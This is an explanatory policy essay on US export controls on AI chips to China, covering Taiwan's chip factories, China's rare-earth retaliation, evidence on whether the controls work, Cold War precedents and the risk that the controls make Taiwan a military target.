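# When Economic Restrictions on AI Fail: Escalation, Attacks on Chip Factories and the Case for Cooperation

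## AI chips, the factories that make them and the restrictions on their sale

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make such chips. The reasoning is that the strongest AI models need enormous computing power ("compute") to train and run, and that this power comes from a narrow range of advanced chips. A country that can neither buy nor make those chips should therefore fall behind in AI and in its military uses. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman's *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, China sees the restrictions as an attempt to contain its economic and military growth. China has responded with its own controls on minerals that American factories need.

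So far the United States and China have used licences and tariffs against each other. But most of the chips in question come from Taiwan, an island about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast that Beijing claims as its territory, so the dispute could become military. Either government could escalate to more dangerous forms of pressure. China, the restricted state, might blockade, seize or destroy the Taiwanese factories that supply its rival. The United States, the restricting state, might conclude that trade rules have failed to hold China back and turn to sabotage or to strikes on Chinese chip factories and data centres.

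### From design to data centre

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. Bradford and colleagues note that the processor in an iPhone 13 has fifteen billion of them; the largest AI chips have more than a hundred billion. Manufacturers label each generation of chip technology with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 7nm, 3nm and now 2nm. The labels stopped matching the size of any actual part long ago, but a smaller number still means a newer generation, which packs in more transistors and does more calculation with the same electricity. "Leading-edge" chips are those made with the newest processes.

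Most AI chips are designed by companies that own no chip factories. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of multiplications at once. Most of an AI model's computation is multiplication. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuits in code, use specialised software to turn the code into a physical layout, and send the layout to a manufacturer. Rivals can also design fast chips, but they lack the body of AI software that programmers have written since 2007 for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Customers who switch have to rewrite and retest much of their software.

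The manufacturer makes the chips in a fabrication plant, or fab. Machines there coat a silicon wafer the width of a dinner plate with thin films, project a pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat this for dozens of layers over several months. Projecting the pattern, called lithography, is the hardest step to copy. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second and steers the resulting light with mirrors, because glass would absorb it. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China, but it does sell China older ones that use deep ultraviolet light. Even these have no Chinese substitute for volume manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.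 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relies on the older machines for its 7nm production.

A company that buys the machines still has to learn to use them well. A leading-edge process has well over a thousand steps, and a small error in one can ruin a wafer, so achieving a high share of working chips takes years of adjustments. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is better at this than anyone else. Samsung and Intel also work at the leading edge, but engineers have to redo much of the layout of a chip designed for TSMC before either company can make it, which can take a year or more.

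A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wiring. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Before the processor can be used to train a model, a factory must mount it and its memory stacks side by side on a base of very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

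Server makers then put the packaged chips on circuit boards, often eight to a server and lately 72 to a cabinet. Data-centre operators link thousands of chips through fast networks so that they can work together on one model. Such a data centre is hard to hide because it needs a large building, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town. Its owner can rent the chips to a customer on another continent, who can then use the computing power without importing the hardware.

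### Taiwan's share and the Arizona plants

TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, and nearly all of its 2nm chips come from Taiwan, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* gives the same figure for Taiwan as a whole. The two figures measure slightly different things because TSMC also has a working fab in the United States, though that fab currently changes the total very little.

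TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 with a budget of $12 billion. The plan has since grown to $265 billion for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Most of this has not been built yet. The dates below for the second and third fabs draw on the October 2026 statement by TSMC's chairman in UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

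| Arizona plant | Process | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm | Building complete, equipment going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and its successor | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | – | Ground broken in March 2026 |
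| Fifth fab | – | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |
| Two packaging plants | – | Planned; TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Asia |

Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first fab in 2026, and AMD, a rival of Nvidia, has shipped millions of server processors made there. For AI, the last row of the table matters most. An AI processor made in Arizona still has to travel to Taiwan for packaging, Mint reports, so the American fab does not yet give TSMC's customers a supply that could survive the loss of the island. Intel may win some of the packaging work. The rest of the system has no spare capacity either. At the December ceremony, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to share. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that less than 2 per cent of the cutting-edge chips used in the United States are made there, and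 promised to raise that share to 40 per cent and then 50.

### The American controls, 2022 to 2025

Governments have two main legal tools for this kind of pressure. Export controls apply to goods, software or services, and require the seller to get a licence before sending a listed item to certain countries or buyers. Sanctions apply to a person, company or government, and typically freeze its assets and forbid others to deal with it. The US used sanctions when it penalised two Chinese companies in late 2026 over alleged ties to Cuban oil shipping, an episode covered in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The chip restrictions are export controls, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for goods others may buy freely. The list resembles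 sanctions because it targets particular companies, but it does not freeze their assets.

The rules of October 2022 covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. They applied well beyond American exporters, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or tools. Every leading chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC needs American permission to make a controlled chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

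BIS decides which chips count as advanced using a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia then sold China chips with the same processing power but slower connections. BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the revision replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The revision also covered more chipmaking tools and extended licensing to 43 countries to prevent resale through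 third parties. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. In December 2024, BIS extended its authority over foreign-made tools and placed controls on high-bandwidth memory.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a more ambitious scheme, the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners, including Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive could expect refusal. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration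 announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July it allowed sales to resume. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* mentions a deal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from AI chips sold in China. In December 2025 President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20.

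Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for exporting H200s to China. BIS would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country. Beijing, however, wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors and restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

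On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason. At the time, it was under heavy scrutiny in Washington over its compliance with the controls. The rules still formally allow licensed sales of these chips, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

### China's mineral controls

China's strongest reply has been to use its own chokepoint, rare earths. These are 17 metals, several of them essential to the powerful magnets in electric motors and missiles. The National, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that in 2024 China did 60 per cent of the mining and 91 per cent of the refining of rare earths for magnets.

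In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of both, and of antimony, to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the ban as widely seen as retaliation for the tightening of chip controls. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. In October 2025 it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had done with chips.

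Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended the October measures for a year. The measures continued to affect American policy after the meeting. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes Washington's softer line on technology to alarm over the mineral controls.

The suspensions now run on short extensions. The pause on the October 2025 controls lasts until 10 January 2027, and the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban lasts until 27 January. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the licensing of seven rare earths from April 2025 was never suspended. Those seven include the dysprosium and terbium that high-performance magnets need.

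### Rented chips and the bills before Congress

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours. By March 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian operator on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project.

A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP per chip, this threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the Malaysian project. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires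 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its authority, and it had supported a bill to change that, but the bill has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the question of whether the agency can do all of this without new legislation. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade the practice, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks.

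Congress may settle part of the matter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence act. Neither chamber has yet passed the final text, though some version of the act has become law every year for decades.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and has its own provisions against remote access.
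- The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools, and would impose the limits on their companies if talks fail.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The Match Act addresses this gap. An earlier draft would have banned the foreign companies from servicing those machines, and the current one would require them to get American permission. Passing the bill would also make the controls harder to bargain with, because a president can loosen a BIS rule alone, as happened with the H200, but changing a statute takes Congress.

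### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

If either government went beyond trade rules and launched an attack, international lawyers would judge it partly by whether it was pre-emptive or preventive. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute whether Egypt was really about to attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was years from building one. Many lawyers accept some right to pre-empt an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a right to attack preventively.

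Strikes over AI would nearly always be preventive, because a lead in compute builds up over months and years of buying chips and training models, during which no attack is imminent. The exception people worry about is a state that believes its rival is weeks from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could impose its will on everyone else. That state might regard bombing a data centre as self-defence, while its rival would consider the attack unprovoked.

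## The case for keeping the restrictions, and the evidence on whether they have failed

A government considering measures beyond trade rules must first decide whether those rules are working. Defenders of the American controls judge them by a modest standard. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, argues that the controls aim to slow and shrink China's progress in advanced AI and can succeed without stopping it.

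A lab with too few chips trains smaller models, takes longer over each one and runs fewer experiments in between. If it uses weaker domestic chips, it needs more of them, along with more electricity and more buildings. The delay gives American companies time to improve and sell their own systems. Some people in the industry instead want to use that time to develop AI more slowly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only as far as their lead over China allows.

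Chips also limit how widely a country can use a model after training it. Every answer takes computing power, so a country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, ran into this problem in July 2025. Its Kimi K2 model beat some American rivals on tests of coding and science, but it ran so slowly that it drew complaints, which Moonshot publicly acknowledged within days, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* recounts.

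Defenders deny that the controls started China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and wrote chip self-sufficiency into its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019.

The controls might also help in a negotiation. China has little reason to accept limits on AI if it expects to do well in a race without them. A shortage of chips makes that race less attractive, and the United States could offer to end the shortage as part of an agreement, much as states give up weapons under an arms treaty rather than before one. On this view, lifting the controls early would lose this leverage without winning back much goodwill, since most of the diplomatic damage was done in 2022.

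Opponents reply that an agreement needs trust as well as leverage, that Washington already has plenty of leverage, and that every further year of controls reduces trust. Washington also probably does not have such a trade in mind. In the summer of 2025 Trump let Nvidia's H20 and American chip-design software back into China, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their modern successors. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer, and leverage is of little use in a negotiation if Washington always wants more of it before negotiating.

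People who call the controls a failure may mean that Chinese models have caught up, that Chinese chipmakers have caught up, that restricted chips reach Chinese companies anyway, or that the controls harm the United States more than they help it. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese labs publish the weights of most of their best models, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American labs keep theirs private. Analysts therefore often use the lag between open-weight and closed models to estimate how far China lags behind the United States.

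*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on a general index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to score as high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grew because 29 days passed without a better open model, and it will shrink abruptly when one appears.

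The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, close to Raschka's three. Barry's and Raschka's figures therefore differ mainly because they measure different skills, and partly because Barry published in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

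The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that Moonshot's previous model did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind. Public indexes also can't include unreleased models, which would widen the true gap if they were American and narrow it if they were Chinese.

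It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested that the overall gap could widen to nine months.

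China has not caught up by any of these measures, but it is closer than its computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, calculated that an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

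Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design changes. If the Institute for Progress is right, chip controls have a larger effect than the model gap suggests, but China has offset about half of that effect through distillation, which chip controls don't prevent because a lab needs only an internet connection to question an American model.

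The controls do not explain the whole compute gap, however. Heffernan notes that Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Chinese companies would presumably have spent more if they could have bought better chips, but American companies are also much richer, and the two causes are hard to separate.

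### Chinese computing power and chip factories

The most detailed count of each country's chips is in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI) and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025.

Harithas used shipment data and other figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On the American side, AI labs and the largest cloud companies accounted for 13.26 million accelerators and smaller data-centre operators for another 1.05 million. On the Chinese side he counted three groups:

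- 790,000 of the Nvidia chips with slower connections that China bought before the October 2023 rules
- 1.9 million H20s and similar chips
- 1.9 million Ascend processors from Huawei, the telecoms company that is also China's main designer of AI chips

The three-to-one ratio understates the American lead because it counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. If all the chips in the second group were H20s, their total TPP would equal that of about 285,000 H100s. But Harithas left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. He also assumed deliveries that the 2025 halt in H20 sales may have reduced.

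Later estimates count China's chips in "H100-equivalents". In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million by adding up legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and foreign rentals. A companion ChinaTalk article got the same figure from demand. Its author estimated that Chinese AI services and training runs need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are in use at any moment. The agreement between the two figures depends on that assumption, and the author considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

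The Institute for Progress has since estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This matches the CSIS number only by coincidence, because CSIS counted chips of every strength. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, or about seven times as much to the United States. The sixteenfold figure refers to computing power for training.

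Harithas himself doubts that national totals matter much. He argues that China needs only one lab with enough chips to match the best American training runs, and he thought it could already assemble clusters of 100,000 GPUs and could later build clusters of several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* is more sceptical, because Chinese AI companies would have to pool their chips despite competing fiercely.

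Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite images and working out how much electricity the chips could draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to some 81,000 H100s. The site may be Huawei's largest in China, yet it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

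China has the electricity for bigger sites but cannot make enough good chips to fill them. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, and each pass adds cost and another chance of error. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7nm chips worked in September 2026, against 90 per cent at TSMC. To make as many usable chips as TSMC, SMIC would have to process about three and a half times as much silicon.

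Chinese lithography machines are further behind. A Shanghai company announced one for the much older 28nm generation in 2023, but no factory has used it. Huawei reportedly has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, and CSIS described a plan to make 5nm chips by 2026. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that SMIC has made some 5nm chips with older machines, but at a much lower yield than TSMC's. The main parts of Huawei's newest AI processors still come from SMIC's 7nm line. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argued in 2025 that being stuck at this stage rules out one of the main ways to improve a chip, packing in more transistors.

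Memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the ones Nvidia ships. Some of Huawei's output is not fully Chinese. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so this was enough for a million processors. As of spring 2026, much of Huawei's production still drew on stockpiled TSMC dies.

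The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun making high-bandwidth memory on a small scale, and Huawei has brought its next training chip forward to early 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Even so, Heffernan cites an Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia will stay three to four years ahead of Huawei for the rest of the decade. The best evidence that the controls on chipmaking equipment are working is that China lags by years in chips but by months in models.

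### Smuggled and rented chips

AI chips are much easier to smuggle than the machines that make them, which are few, heavy and hard to install without help. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro to buy $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The servers then went to Malaysia. Mint reported in mid-2025 that about $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April. Nobody has a reliable total, and ChinaTalk names smuggling as one of the two largest uncertainties in its estimate.

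FDD regards the black market as evidence that the controls hurt, since buyers would not otherwise pay its prices. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, without warranties or updates, while a lab training a large model needs thousands of matching chips that run reliably for weeks. This is a good answer on smuggling, but it does not apply to rented chips, the other large uncertainty, because a foreign data centre can offer a large, uniform, professionally maintained cluster.

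Chinese labs have made heavy use of rented foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. In clusters good enough to train the most advanced models, rented chips made up a third of the computing power, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

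Moonshot appears to be the most exposed. It rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, according to Reuters sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It has been releasing a major model about every six months. If it lost all foreign access, it would expect that interval to grow to 12 months or more, and one source put its next flagship, Kimi K4, at around the middle of 2027. The same source said computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for data centres in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is also behind schedule with its next large model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

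These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot did not comment. Labs other than Moonshot and Alibaba would suffer less. Triolo told VOA that Alibaba also relies on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

Until November 2026, the controls had a very large gap, and Chinese companies probably used it to build some of their best models. Yet Moonshot's predicament also supports the defenders of the controls. If losing foreign chips would double the time between its models, then Chinese chips are a poor substitute and the underlying shortage is real. Much now depends on whether the Commerce Department firmly enforces the November rule on overseas data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that it will, and points out that the rule does not yet cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States.

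### How the Cold War controls weakened

The United States has tried similar restrictions before. From 1949 to 1994, it worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris and agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes several ways CoCom weakened over time.

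CoCom's members wanted to restrict only militarily important goods, but their lists grew because most advanced technology has both civilian and military uses, and officials found it safer to add an item than to explain later why they had left it off. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed for tighter limits even on ordinary personal computers. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to resent them.

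Exceptions also multiplied during the détente of the 1970s, when CoCom's members granted themselves thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Each exception made it harder to refuse the next country's request.

The Soviet Union stole and smuggled what it could not buy. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics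 from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

The present controls have followed a similar path. Their scope has expanded repeatedly since 2022, but Washington also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their factories in China, and later approved sales of the H200.

The task is harder now in some respects. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Without a modern CoCom to make decisions apply everywhere at once, American officials negotiate with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile chips and machines.

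China is also better than the Soviet Union was at using the foreign technology it gets. Soviet factories struggled to absorb such technology because their managers had quotas to meet and little reason to innovate. The managers of one chemical plant made its British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to say how many hands to use and which way to turn. Chinese companies took foreign knowledge of solar panels and batteries and came to dominate both industries.

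CoCom still had some effect, and it took decades to erode. Philip Hanson, a historian of Soviet technology, judged that it was probably an important constraint on Soviet military power. An official who ran the Pentagon's side of CoCom estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

The speed of erosion matters because CSIS expects the AI controls to become more effective over time. Harithas thinks China can match American training runs for now with a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips, but that by 2030 a single leading model may require millions of GPUs, too many to obtain this way. If so, the controls will constrain China more just as enforcement is likely to weaken. Defenders who expect the decisive years of AI to come soon can accept considerable erosion later. But if the rivalry lasts as long as the Cold War did, CoCom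 is a worrying precedent.

### Costs and Chinese self-reliance

Critics, most directly Castro (2026) in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors include corporations. He writes that five years ago Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips and Chinese programmers built their software on its CUDA platform. Companies then turned to domestic suppliers because their access to American chips might end with the next rule change. Huawei gained customers and money for research at Nvidia's expense.

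The defenders' reply, that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, answers only part of this. The 2014 fund shows what the Chinese government wanted, but Chinese companies mostly kept buying Nvidia's chips because they were better. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to go along with the government's plan, and so probably sped up the shift to self-sufficiency.

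But lifting the restrictions would not necessarily reverse it. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, and it has told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. Castro takes this as proof that China learned from the controls to avoid dependence, while FDD takes it as proof that China would never have accepted dependence. FDD expects Chinese companies to use any relaxation to stockpile American chips and copy what they can. On either reading, American chipmakers are unlikely to regain their old market in China.

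The critics' favourite example of ingenuity under pressure is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model close to the American frontier in January 2025 after using far fewer chips than its rivals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites it as evidence that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Swanson and Tobin, in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, attribute DeepSeek's success partly to Washington's slow rule-making. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the rules were revised in October 2023. DeepSeek also published many of its efficient methods, so rivals with more chips can use them too.

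The restrictions directly cost American companies money, but less than they might. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2026 that the company had largely conceded the Chinese market, and CSIS warns that lost sales mean less money for research. For now, though, TSMC cannot make enough advanced chips for all its customers, so Nvidia can usually sell elsewhere what it does not sell to China. The loss would matter more if demand fell or if Huawei began to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

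Critics also blame the controls for friction with allies and Chinese retaliation over minerals, and some say they raise the risk of war over Taiwan. Chatham House adds that Washington's frequent reversals leave suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan, a problem caused more by the reversals than by the controls themselves.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. He also said that the move to domestic chips makes China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, the controls will give the United States more bargaining power in the next few years than later.

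## The view that restrictions make Taiwan a target

Some critics of the chip controls worry more about Taiwan than about Nvidia's sales or Huawei's progress. Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that the island's chip industry helps protect it from attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. The critics fear that the controls weaken the shield by leaving China with less to lose, and may even give it a new reason to attack.

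### The silicon shield

The idea comes in two versions, both of which Taipei Times (2026) calls myths. In the first, the world needs Taiwan's chips so badly that other countries, led by the United States, would come to its aid. In the second, China's export industries also need the chips, so Beijing would not dare to invade. American export controls mainly affect China's need for the chips, while the new fabs in Arizona affect America's.

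China probably could not capture the factories and run them. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force". A captured fab would still need Dutch lithography machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and those countries' governments could cut off all three. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, cite reports that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced machines remotely. In 2022 a Chinese economist called for seizing TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, doubts that Beijing plans to get better chips by conquest, since it keeps spending on its own factories and luring away Taiwanese engineers.

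McCallion, a fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, is equally sceptical that chips deter China. If Beijing fears losing Taiwan's chips, it can wait until it makes its own. If it is willing to risk war with the United States over the island, a chip shortage would add little to the harm it already risks. On this view, the chip industry makes little difference to Beijing's decision either way.

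### How the controls could turn the shield into a target

Powers-Riggs, of CSIS, and Bresnick, of Georgetown University, give the fullest statement of the view that the controls endanger Taiwan in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025). They argue that Taiwan's chip industry protected it while the United States and China both relied on the same factories, but that the controls have since cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips. China would therefore lose less if production stopped, while the United States would lose more than before, because its lead in AI rests on those chips. On this view, China could slow the United States by stopping production, even if it never made a chip in a captured factory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, likewise concludes that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI,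 partly because China has invested so heavily in its own factories.

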